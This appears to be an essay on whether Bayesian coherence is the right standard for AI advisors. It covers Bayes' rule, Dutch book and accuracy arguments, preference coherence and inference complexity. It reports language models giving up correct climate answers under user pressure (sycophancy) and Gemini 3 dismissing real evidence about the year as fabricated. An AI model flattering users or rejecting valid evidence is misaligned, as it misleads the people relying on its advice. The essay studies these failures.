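# Is Bayesian coherence the right target for aligned AI advisors?

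## What it means for an AI advisor to be Bayesian

An AI advisor is an AI system that answers questions or recommends actions to a person who then decides what to do. When users dispute its answers, offer evidence or say they are experts, the advisor has to work out how much to change its mind, if at all. Bayesian coherence is one standard for how much it should change. A Bayesian advisor has a degree of belief in each claim, keeps those degrees consistent with the laws of probability, and revises them by Bayes' rule.

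Two recent cases show why a standard is needed. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a study of up to 33 AI models in 13 languages at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya (allAfrica, 2026). The models answered 90% of neutral climate questions correctly, according to Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026). When the researchers repeatedly challenged correct answers, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points across 15 models, according to EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026). In *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, Illingworth (2026) notes that the models abandoned most of these answers at the first objection, and criticizes the study for giving no results by model for this experiment. Illingworth ran a small retest of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with 27 conversations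 in which the user simply disagreed, pretended to be an expert or argued from made-up evidence. Only one of the three gave in, so the average probably hides large differences between products.

The user in the climate study was wrong, but a year earlier Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, at first failed to persuade a model of something true. Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), and told it that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. It kept answering that the year was 2024. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that when Karpathy showed it news articles and images from 2025,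 its replies dismissed them as fabrications. Once the model had access to live information, its replies accepted the date and included an apology.

Telling the advisor to trust users more would have helped Karpathy but made the climate answers worse, and telling it to stand firm would have done the reverse. An advisor needs a way to judge how much a particular objection should change its beliefs. The question is whether Bayes' rule is the right one to aim for.

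### Credences and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, so someone who is 80% confident of rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms for credences. The first, probabilism, is that credences should behave like probabilities. None should be negative, the credences in a set of possibilities that cover every case without overlapping should sum to 1, and the credence in a claim should equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. The second, conditionalization, is a rule for responding to new evidence. The reasoner should lower the credence in every possibility the evidence rules out to zero, then scale up the rest by a common factor so that they again sum to 1 and keep the same ratios to one another.

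The credence before a given piece of evidence is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.20 means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless for this claim, and a ratio below 1 means the evidence counts against the claim. The new credence is the resulting odds divided by one plus those odds.

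The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives an example with real frequencies. Of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, about 2.4 million died that year, so the chance that a randomly chosen one died is 0.0087. Suppose we learn that this person was 75 or older. About 57% of those who died were that old, compared with 5.6% of those who survived, which gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 10. The posterior probability of death is 0.082, which is still low despite the strong evidence because the prior was so low.

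### A user who says B

The same arithmetic applies when the evidence is a person's opinion. Suppose an advisor faces a question with four options and assigns a credence of 0.50 to A, 0.20 to B, and 0.15 each to C and D. The user says the answer is B.

What matters is user reliability, the probability r that what the user asserts on this kind of question is correct. If B is the right answer, the user says B with probability r. If B is wrong, the user says B only by making a mistake, which has probability 1 − r, and by landing on B out of the three wrong options. Assume that mistaken users pick evenly among the wrong options. Then the probability of hearing B when B is wrong is (1 − r)/3, and the likelihood ratio is r divided by that:

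likelihood ratio = 3r/(1 − r)

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, use this formula as the benchmark for an experiment on small language models. For the advisor above it gives these results:

| User reliability r | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for B | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
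| 0.70 | 7 | 0.64 | 0.23 |

At r = 0.25 the user does no better than random guessing, so the advisor should not change its credences. Below that, the user's answer of B should lower the advisor's credence in B. At r = 0.4 the credence in B rises to 0.33 and A remains the best answer. At r = 0.7 it rises to 0.64 and the advisor should switch to B. The two options tie at r of about 0.45, so two advisors that both apply Bayes' rule correctly will give different answers if one considers the user a fairly good judge and the other a middling one. Bayes' rule does not supply r, so the advisor has to estimate it, perhaps from the way the user writes or from a claim to be a doctor. The estimate can be wrong, or it can be a range rather than a number.

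The result also depends on the assumption about mistakes. Real people tend to make the same mistakes. If B is the popular misconception, and users who are wrong choose it 80% of the time, then a user with r = 0.7 produces a likelihood ratio of only about 2.9, and the posterior for B is 0.42 instead of 0.64.

An advisor can also go wrong by treating repetition as new evidence. A person who believes B will say B again when challenged, whether or not B is true, so a second "it's B" with no new reason has a likelihood ratio close to 1. If the advisor counted each statement as new evidence, at r = 0.4, its probability for B would rise from 0.20 to 0.33, then 0.50, then 0.67, all based on one opinion.

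The climate answers should not have changed, because the prior was strong. If an advisor gives a true-or-false claim a credence of 0.99, and a user who is right 70% of the time on such claims denies it, the likelihood ratio against the claim is 0.7/0.3 and the credence falls to about 0.98. An advisor with well-founded confidence can therefore treat the user's opinion as evidence and still give the same answer.

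### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Bayesian coherence means having credences that obey the probability axioms and change by Bayes' rule. It only constrains how credences fit together, so an advisor can be coherent and badly wrong. Suppose an advisor is 99% sure that the year is 2024, and a user shows it an article dated 2025. The advisor reasons that anyone can forge an article, and treats this one as only ten times more probable if the year is 2025 than if it is 2024. Its credence in 2025 rises from 0.01 to about 0.09. Nobody has shown that Gemini 3 reasoned this way when it argued with Karpathy, but a coherent reasoner with those inputs would have argued too. Coherence would not rule out either of its mistakes, which are a prior that ignores how long people use models after the training data ends and too high an estimate of forgery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out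 that the two core norms do not even settle whether seeing a hundred black ravens should make one expect the next to be black. Some coherent priors lead to that expectation and others lead to the opposite one.

An advisor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out true, so about 70% of the claims it puts at 0.7 should be correct. Accuracy is how close those probabilities are to the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is coherent and well calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A forecaster who says 90% before most wet days and 5% before most dry ones is far more accurate.

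The advantage of coherence is that one can check it without knowing the right answer. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test language models. It asks a model for its prior in an outcome, for the probability of the evidence if the outcome happens and if it does not, and for its posterior, then compares that posterior with the one Bayes' rule derives from the other numbers. In the four-option case, a model might put B at 0.20 and the chance of the user saying B at 0.4 if B is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. Its posterior should then be 0.33, so a reported 0.60 is incoherent whatever the correct option is. Atwell and colleagues value this most for moral and policy questions, where no answer key exists. However, a model with absurd priors and likelihoods can still pass if its posterior follows from them.

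### Credences, statements and actions

So far the advisor's credence has been a stipulated number, but a language model produces text, and a researcher has to get a credence from that text. Atwell and colleagues ask for percentages and treat the replies as "behavioral commitments", without assuming that they match any state inside the model. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, object that a number given on request need not agree with the confidence the same model conveys in ordinary prose, which is what users read. They instead take a prose reply and ask how much a risk-neutral speaker who gave it would pay for a bet worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. That price is the credence the reply expresses.

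What an advisor says can differ widely from what it believes. Botas and colleagues imagine an employee who is nearly certain that a deal will fail but tells a hopeful boss that it "might not work out but there is still hope". The employee has softened the statement without changing the credence. Likewise, an advisor could hold B at 0.33, as Bayes' rule requires, and still write a reply so accommodating that the user thinks B is the more likely answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, trace the difficulty to the user being both a source of claims and the audience for the reply. Agreement may therefore come from giving the claim too much weight or from wanting to please the person who made it.

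What a deployed advisor does depends on more than its model. The system may also include a search tool, instructions from the company that runs it, and a person who must approve certain steps. Gemini 3, for example, gave the wrong year without an internet connection and the right one with it. Actions also depend on stakes. A credence of 0.64 is enough for answering a pub quiz question but far too low for choosing the dose of a dangerous drug. A designer can also impose a fixed rule that limits what the advisor does regardless of its credences, such as never changing a prescription without a pharmacist's approval. An advisor under such a rule can have coherent credences and still decline to act on them.

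Anyone who proposes Bayesian coherence as a target should say what must be coherent. The classical theory is about credences. In experiments on language models, researchers observe statements and infer the rest. A bad advisor does harm mostly through what people or systems do with its advice.

### Sycophancy, stubbornness and who is objecting

From here on, sycophancy means moving further toward a user's view than the evidence in that view warrants, and stubbornness means moving less than the available evidence warrants. With r = 0.4, an advisor that raises B from 0.20 to 0.64 is sycophantic, and one that stays at 0.20 is stubborn. The climate study found sycophancy in models, and Karpathy encountered stubbornness.

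Both definitions depend on the word "warrants", which researchers interpret differently. Botas and colleagues count any movement toward the user's apparent attitude as pandering if the user has supplied no new evidence. Atwell and colleagues hold that an opinion is itself evidence, which a rational agent should take into account. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Botas and colleagues chose questions about the world on which users are very unlikely to know anything that the model does not. The warranted likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and any systematic movement is an error. They accept that a patient who changes their mind on hearing a doctor's diagnosis is not being sycophantic. One of Atwell and colleagues' measures isolates the extra movement when an opinion comes from the user instead of a third party. It would not detect the error of an advisor that believed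 everybody far too readily, though their separate check against Bayes' rule could.

Shapira and colleagues add that one must judge an update by the support available at the time, because credible evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer and a baseless assertion is sometimes true. They use Bayes' rule as a standard for whether an update is warranted, but warn that the quantities it requires are usually unknown in ordinary conversation.

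All of this concerns users rather than overseers, the people or bodies entitled to correct, retrain or switch off the advisor, such as the developer or a hospital's safety board. When a user says that a dose is too high, that is evidence about the dose. When the safety board tells the advisor to stop recommending doses, the board may also have evidence, but its instruction gives the advisor a reason to comply that does not depend on the board being right about pharmacology. The advisor can comply without changing its credence. One person can be both a user and an overseer. A user can also falsely claim to be an overseer, and the advisor has to weigh that claim like any other assertion. It is harder to say whether a Bayesian advisor would accept correction for its own reasons or would need a fixed rule than to say how it should treat a user's opinion on a quiz question.

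### The rival standards

There are four main alternatives to exact Bayesian coherence. The most modest is approximate reasoning, in which the advisor uses whatever shortcuts give good answers in the computing time available, because full Bayesian calculation takes too much computation. The second replaces the single probability distribution with a set of distributions, called a credal set, so an advisor unsure whether r is 0.4 or 0.7 would report a credence in B between 0.33 and 0.64. The third, tempering, discounts evidence by raising the likelihood to a power below 1. With a power of one half, the user with r = 0.7 moves B to about 0.40 instead of 0.64. Tempering is mainly used to guard against misspecification, which occurs when no hypothesis the reasoner considers describes how the evidence was really produced. Fourth, designers could give the advisor stubborn priors on selected questions,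 so that no argument a user makes in conversation is likely to shift its credence.

There are three kinds of evidence on these proposals, considered here in turn. Theoretical arguments and formal models establish what each standard would achieve if an advisor met it. Experiments on language models test how close existing systems come to meeting these standards, and studies of people who take the advice test whether the advice improves their decisions.

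## Theoretical arguments for coherence and what they leave open

Philosophers defend Bayesian coherence mainly by arguing that people with incoherent beliefs can be led to accept bets that are guaranteed to lose money, or that their beliefs are less accurate than they could be. Both arguments assume a person who bets or forms beliefs on their own behalf. An advisor's answers matter mostly because of what another person does with them, so we need to check whether each argument also applies to advisors.

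### Bets that lose whatever happens

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a minimal example. Someone has a credence of 0.51 that a statement is true and 0.51 that it is false. If their credences set the prices at which they will bet, they will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for one worth $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they spend $1.02 to get $1 back. If their credences summed to less than 1, a bookmaker could guarantee them a loss by buying the tickets from them instead. Coherent credences prevent this because every bet at the prices they set has an expected value of zero. Any combination of those bets also has an expected value of zero, whereas a combination that always lost money would have a negative one.

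The argument assumes that a person's credence sets the price they consider fair for a bet, that someone who would accept each bet alone would accept both together, and that every dollar is worth the same to them. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, objects that the argument depends on connecting beliefs to preferences, and that preferences are not clearly a matter for the theory of knowledge. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, likewise thinks the argument shows only that incoherence is imprudent.

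The Dutch book argument, which holds that incoherence exposes an agent to a sure loss, is hard to apply to an advisor that owns nothing. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive its winnings and might not care about money if it could. Researchers can still check a model's stated probabilities for Dutch books, but any real loss would fall on the user. For example, a shop owner might ask a model on Monday what to pay for a contract worth $1 if a shipment is late, and on Tuesday what to pay for one worth $1 if it is on time. If the owner follows both answers and pays $1.02 in total, he loses two cents whether or not the shipment is late. Such a loss requires a user who acts on both answers and a seller who profits from the mismatch, so incoherence seems likely to cost users more when an advisor helps with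 trading or insurance than when it answers history questions.

### Bets against a predictable overreaction

The two-ticket example supports the probability axioms but not Bayes' rule. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits Ian Hacking with noticing in 1967 that someone whose credences always obey the axioms is safe from a Dutch book at each moment, whatever rule they use to change those credences. The philosophers David Lewis and Paul Teller responded with arguments that use bets placed at different times.

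The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives numbers for their argument, which fit a medical case. An advisor has a credence of 0.2 that a patient has an infection, 0.2 that tomorrow's test will be positive, and 0.1 that both are true. By Bayes' rule, a positive test should raise its credence in infection to 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. The advisor will in fact go to 0.6, and a bookmaker knows this. The bookmaker makes three trades:

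1. Today, sell the advisor a ticket worth 10 cents if the test is positive, for 2 cents.
2. Today, buy from the advisor a ticket worth $1 if the patient is infected, for 50 cents. If the test is negative, the deal is off and the money goes back.
3. Tomorrow, if the test is positive, sell the advisor a ticket worth $1 if the patient is infected, for 60 cents.

The advisor considers each price fair when it trades, but loses 2 cents in every case:

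| Outcome | Trade 1 | Trade 2 | Trade 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative test | −$0.02 | off | not made | −$0.02 |
| Positive test, infected | +$0.08 | −$0.50 | +$0.40 | −$0.02 |
| Positive test, not infected | +$0.08 | +$0.50 | −$0.60 | −$0.02 |

If the test is positive, the advisor buys back for 60 cents what it sold for 50, losing 10 cents. The first trade only spreads this loss so that the advisor also loses something when the test is negative. If the advisor underreacted to positive tests, the bookmaker would reverse the second and third trades and keep the first.

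The bookmaker has to know in advance which way the advisor will err, and both sides have to know what evidence could arrive. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, J. Dmitri Gallow argued in 2019 that such assumptions about possible evidence are far from trivial. They suit a laboratory test better than a conversation, where a user can say almost anything. But the first condition is easy to meet if an advisor reliably gives in to pressure, because sycophancy is a bias with a known direction. A user who knows that a second objection will change the advisor's answer can plan accordingly.

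### Accuracy without bets

Joyce wanted a reason for coherence that would persuade someone who cared only about accuracy, and illustrated it with a person who has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.2 in its denial. If the penalty is the average squared error, this person's penalty is 0.10 if the claim is true (errors of 0.4 and 0.2) and 0.50 if it is false (errors of 0.6 and 0.8). Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would have given lower penalties in both cases, 0.09 and 0.49.

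A graph shows why this always works. If the two credences are the coordinates of a point, coherent pairs lie on the straight line from (1, 0), where the claim is certainly true, to (0, 1), where it is certainly false. Moving from any point off the line to the nearest point on it brings you closer to both ends, so it reduces the error whether the claim is true or false.

Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, attacked two of the six axioms that Joyce used to define a measure of accuracy, and argued that Joyce's proof fails without them. Later proofs assume less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out a theorem that covers every continuous and strictly proper measure. A measure is strictly proper if anyone with coherent credences expects their own credences to score better than any others. On any measure the theorem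 covers, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible case, and no coherent set does. Philosophers still disagree about why a measure of accuracy must be strictly proper.

The theorem implies that an incoherent set of credences is less accurate than some coherent set, but not that it is less accurate than every coherent set. Suppose A is true. An advisor with credences of 0.01 in A and 0.99 in not-A is coherent, and its squared errors sum to 1.96. Another advisor has credences of 0.6 in A and 0.45 in not-A, which are incoherent, but its squared errors sum to 0.36. Moving the second advisor to the nearest coherent pair, 0.575 and 0.425, would reduce its sum by about 0.001. Giving the first advisor the second one's incoherent credences would reduce its sum by 1.6. A developer who could fix only one of these faults should fix the first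 advisor's inaccurate prior.

Repairing incoherence can even make a correct credence wrong. The encyclopedia describes an objection by Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson in which someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, but has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. The obvious repair is to lower tails to 0.3, but that pair is less accurate than the original if the coin lands tails. On the squared-error measure, the coherent pairs that are more accurate however the coin lands all have heads between about 0.53 and 0.57, which contradicts the known chance. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew have defended the accuracy argument against this objection. For an advisor, I would put the evidence about the coin ahead of a guaranteed but tiny gain in accuracy, and lower tails to 0.3.

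### What accuracy means for somebody else

The accuracy argument suits an advisor better than the betting one, since users generally want its probabilities to be close to the truth. But it also assumes that holding a credence does not change the facts. The encyclopedia discusses a mind-reader who makes a claim true or false depending on what you believe about it, so that only one set of credences is accurate, and that set is incoherent. Advisors face a milder version of this problem when people act on their forecasts. If a popular advisor tells depositors that a bank will probably fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. The proof requires comparing two forecasts while holding the outcome fixed, which isn't possible when the forecast affects the outcome.

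Users also care about some errors more than others. If a claim's importance is constant, the measure can give it a fixed extra weight and remain strictly proper. Levinstein argues, however, that importance sometimes depends on what is true, and shows that the resulting measures are no longer strictly proper. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of being allergic to a drug, and errors count ten times as heavily if the allergy is real. An advisor that wanted to minimize its expected penalty would then report a 34% chance of allergy. It would be better to report 5%, so that the user knows how likely the allergy is, and to account for the danger of a reaction in the decision about the drug.

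### Accuracy and Bayes' rule

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace extended the accuracy approach to updating in 2006. They asked which plan for responding to evidence a person should expect to be most accurate, given their prior. In the infection case, the plan must use the same credence after every positive test, whether or not the patient is infected. Under the prior, half of the patients who test positive are expected to be infected, so a credence of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, and 0.6 has 0.26. The same reasoning applies to each possible test result, so the plan with the highest expected accuracy follows Bayes' rule for all of them.

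"Best" here means best by the advisor's own prior. The advisor in the previous section that was 99% sure the year was 2024 would also expect its Bayesian plan to be the most accurate one available. Ray Briggs and Pettigrew removed this reliance on the advisor's prior. They proved that if a plan departs from Bayes' rule, some other combination of prior and plan has a better total accuracy score in every possible case. That combination may start from a different prior, though, and their proof does not identify which prior fits the world.

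Both results assume that the evidence is a true proposition, learned with certainty, from a list of possibilities known beforehand. A user's message often doesn't meet the first two conditions. If a user writes that a test was positive, the advisor hasn't learned that it was. Miriam Schoenfield showed that when evidence may be false or the possibilities aren't mutually exclusive and exhaustive, the plan with the highest expected accuracy is to update on having received the evidence. An advisor would then update on "the user wrote that the test was positive", allowing for the chance that the user misread or invented the result. Much of what looks like a failure of Bayes' rule in conversation could come from updating on the wrong proposition.

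Following Bayes' rule only some of the time may also not help an advisor. Igor Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers simulated groups of people who tossed coins with the same unknown bias, updated on their own tosses, and then averaged their credences with those of other members. A rule that gives a bonus to the hypothesis that best explains the tosses did better than Bayes' rule. Pettigrew replied that the mistake was averaging, and that the other rule merely compensated for it. I think this is right as a defense of Bayes' rule, but it also implies that if an advisor treats users' opinions crudely, making the rest of its reasoning more Bayesian could make its answers worse.

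### Why free evidence should help

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who updates by Bayes' rule and maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The patient in the earlier example has a 0.2 chance of infection. Treatment cures any infection but its side effects cause 3 units of harm, while an untreated infection causes 10. Without the test, treating causes 3 units and waiting causes 0.2 × 10, or 2 on average, so the patient should wait. After a positive test, the chance of infection is 0.5 and waiting would cause 5 units on average, so treatment is better. After a negative test, the chance is 0.125 and waiting causes 1.25 units on average, so waiting is better. The test is positive a fifth of the time, so the expected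 harm with the test is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1.25, or 1.6. The free test therefore reduces expected harm by 0.4 units. It could not have raised the expected harm above 2, because the patient could always have ignored the result and waited.

Treatment is worthwhile whenever the chance of infection is above 0.3. An advisor that overreacts to a positive test and says 0.6 instead of 0.5 does no harm, because it still recommends treatment. Suppose, though, that a worried user says "I'm sure it's infected" half the time, regardless of the facts, and the advisor raises its estimate from 0.2 to 0.4 each time. It will then recommend treatment after each such remark, and the average harm rises from 2 to 2.5. Free evidence makes this advisor's recommendations worse here, so the user would be better off saying nothing.

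Good's theorem also requires that looking at the evidence not affect the events that matter. The benefit is an expectation under the prior, so someone who misjudges the test can lose by taking it. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem does not carry over to people with imprecise credences under the plausible existing decision rules.

The theorem also assumes that the credences, the values and the choice belong to one person. With an advisor, they are usually split. Suppose the side effects would cause this patient 6 units of harm, not the 3 that the advisor assumes. After a positive test, the advisor recommends treatment, although the expected harm from waiting is 5 units. If the patient obeys, the expected harm with the test is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2.2 units, compared with 2 without it, even though the advisor's credences were flawless and its update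 was exactly Bayesian. If the advisor had reported its credence of 0.5 and left the choice to the patient, the patient could have waited, and the expected harm would have been 2 units, the same as without the test.

### Coherent preferences are a separate matter

AI safety researchers often use "coherence" in a stronger sense, to mean that a capable AI system will act as though it maximized expected utility. Coherence in this sense involves preferences as well as credences. An advisor could have coherent credences about a treatment without preferring any outcome to another.

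Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the usual argument, which goes back to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms behaves as if maximizing expected utility. Anyone who violates an axiom will accept a series of trades that ends in a sure loss. Advanced AI will avoid such losses, so it will satisfy the axioms. The axioms are:

- completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them
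- transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C
- continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will risk C for a high enough chance of A, but not if the risk of C is too high
- independence: a preference for A over B survives when each comes with the same chance of some third outcome

Bales finds that the argument fails at continuity. An agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and still pay a penny when the risk is one in a billion or smaller. This agent is not certain to lose anything it values, because it might have suffered the outcome if it hadn't paid, though its choices may seem foolish.

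The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues more broadly that there are no coherence theorems of the kind AI safety researchers cite. The mathematical theorems derive expected-utility maximization from axioms, without reference to exploitation. Dutch book arguments do involve exploitation, but they constrain only credences. The remaining arguments are for the axioms themselves, and Thornley denies that the argument for completeness works for artificial agents.

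Suppose an agent has no preference between treatment A, which adds a year of life, and treatment B, which lets the patient stay at home. If it would still have no preference after A became a dollar cheaper, it isn't indifferent between them. It has a gap in its preferences, which completeness forbids. The supposed danger is that the agent will swap A for B, then swap B for a version of A that costs a dollar more. But it can avoid this loss and keep the gap by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Bales suspects that the completeness argument does succeed if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, not to establish how it decides, but does not argue the point in detail.

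Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, objected that expected-utility maximization rules out no behavior. Even a creature that twitches on the ground maximizes some utility function, one that values exactly those twitches. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that behavior should be judged against the preferences the creature really has. Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the classes. If the assistant's internal preferences favor both better memberships and saving money, the assistant and its makers both have a reason to change it. Grace claims only that this creates an incentive of unknown strength toward coherence, and observes that humans have remained incoherent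 despite it.

I find Grace's weaker claim convincing. It is enough to explain why developers would fix an assistant that wastes its users' money, but it doesn't give them a reason to fill every gap in an advisor's preferences. A patient choosing between a longer life and staying at home may want an advisor with good probabilities and no preference of its own between the two.

### Whether language models have beliefs to make coherent

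These arguments assume that an advisor has credences. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that whether a language model should be coherent depends on its training. A model trained only to predict text succeeds when it matches that text, which is full of contradictions, so there is no reason to require it to be coherent. A belief, by contrast, is defective if it is false. Hofweber and colleagues think that fine-tuning for truthfulness can make truth the standard for a model's internal states too, and that Joyce's accuracy argument then applies to the model as it does to a person.

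They define a model's credence using the probabilities it gives to possible replies when asked whether a claim is true:

credence = probability of assenting ÷ (probability of assenting + probability of dissenting)

If a model would assent to a claim with probability 0.6, dissent with probability 0.2, and otherwise evade the question, its credence in the claim is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. If it would assent to the opposite claim with probability 0.4 and dissent with probability 0.4, its credence there is 0.5. The two credences add up to 1.25, but coherence requires them to add up to 1. The definition therefore allows a model to be incoherent, as it must for a test of coherence to be useful.

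One weak point in the accuracy argument is that fine-tuning may not aim at truth. A common method rewards answers that human raters like, and Hofweber and colleagues concede that this may tie the model to what raters believe rather than to what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the same method as making models better at "telling users what they want to hear". If so, the argument applies less strongly to the models most likely to be sycophantic.

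Herrmann and Levinstein also argue that a model's training goal doesn't settle what it represents. They note that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans still track the truth about many things. They would look inside the model for a representation that is accurate on settled questions, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used in producing answers. Coherence alone can't identify beliefs, because other properties of sentences, such as being true and easy to verify, can have nearly the same structure. Accuracy alone can't either, since when they tested one earlier method for reading truth from a model's internal states, its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the sentences included negations.

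Hofweber and colleagues conclude that Bayes' rule does not yet apply to language models as a norm for updating, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. They treat retraining and direct editing as changes imposed from outside. But they count learning from other people as a source of evidence for humans, and receiving a message from a user seems very similar. An advisor with a search tool or a camera can receive evidence in even more ways. I doubt that their conclusion holds for such an advisor, though their requirement of coherence at a single time may well hold.

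Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, accepts that trained models can closely match Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, but denies that this establishes belief, since a person can calculate correctly within a theory they reject. When a model changes its answer after a challenge, it may have recomputed the reply, taken on a different role, or changed a commitment, and the new answer alone is not enough to tell which. Wu also notes that a model trained only on text learns how often people report things, which may differ from how often those things happen. Bayes' rule does not correct for this unless the model also represents how people choose what to report.

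A developer can use part of the theory without settling any of this. Joyce's geometric argument applies to any list of numbers meant to be close to the truth, so it gives a reason to make an advisor's stated probabilities coherent, whatever produces them. The argument for Bayes' rule also requires a definite prior to update from. If an advisor puts the chance of infection at 0.2 when asked one way and at 0.4 when asked another, Bayes' rule gives a different posterior for each, so the developer must decide which number was the advisor's prior before applying the rule.

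## Limited computation and two designs for a Bayesian advisor

The theorems that favor coherence compare finished sets of credences and leave out the computation needed to produce them. That computation grows so fast with the number of claims that no real advisor can be fully coherent. Researchers have still proposed ways to build Bayes' rule into AI systems. One design puts it in the software that manages a language model, and another trains a new predictor to approximate Bayesian credences.

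### Why exact updating takes too long

Suppose a medical advisor keeps track of 30 symptoms and diseases, each present or absent. They can combine in about a billion ways, and fully coherent credences give every combination a probability. With 300 symptoms and diseases, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. A Bayesian network saves space by storing only how each symptom or disease depends on its direct causes, so fever might depend on flu and malaria but not on a broken ankle. The network fits in memory, but answering a question with it can still require adding up the probabilities of an astronomical number of combinations.

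Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that this calculation, called inference, is NP-hard. A fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. One such problem is 3-SAT, a puzzle with true-or-false variables and conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether any assignment of the variables satisfies all the conditions. The puzzle becomes a network if a fair coin sets each variable and an added node is true only when every condition holds. The probability that this node is true is the number of solutions divided by the number of assignments. With 20 variables and 3 solutions it is 3/1,048,576, and with no solutions it is 0, so a fast way to compute this probability would also be a fast way to decide whether the puzzle has a solution.

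Settling for a rough answer does not help in general. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard to estimate a conditional probability with a guaranteed error of less than one half, although always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most one half. In the puzzle network, an advisor with the stronger guarantee could estimate the probability that the first variable is true, given that all the conditions hold. An estimate of 0.5 or more would mean that the real probability isn't 0, so if the puzzle has a solution, it has one in which that variable is true. Likewise, a lower estimate would mean that a solvable puzzle has a solution in which the variable is false. Fixing the variables one by one in this way would produce a solution if there is one.

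These results concern the worst case, and inference is fast in some networks. If the links form a tree, the time needed grows in proportion to the network's size. The standard exact method takes time exponential in the network's treewidth, which measures how far the network is from being a tree. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2012) shows that no feature of a network's shape other than low treewidth can guarantee fast inference. The proof relies on an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP and on a conjecture about graphs that Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy have since proved.

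An advisor that learns from its users can easily end up with a network in which inference is hard. With one user, the only unknowns are that user's reliability and the truth of each claim, and these form a tree. If a hundred users each comment on the same hundred claims, every user's reliability is linked to every claim. The treewidth is then 100, and the standard method needs tables with more than 2^100 entries.

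Some stronger results about inference have recently lost their support because they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time to solve 3-SAT must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for n variables and some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it separately. Both algorithms also count solutions, as the coin network requires. The affected results include the sharper versions of Chandrasekaran and colleagues' theorems and a 2010 proof by Johan Kwisthout and colleagues, which *Parameterized Complexity Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) cites as a sign that the dependence on treewidth may be unavoidable.

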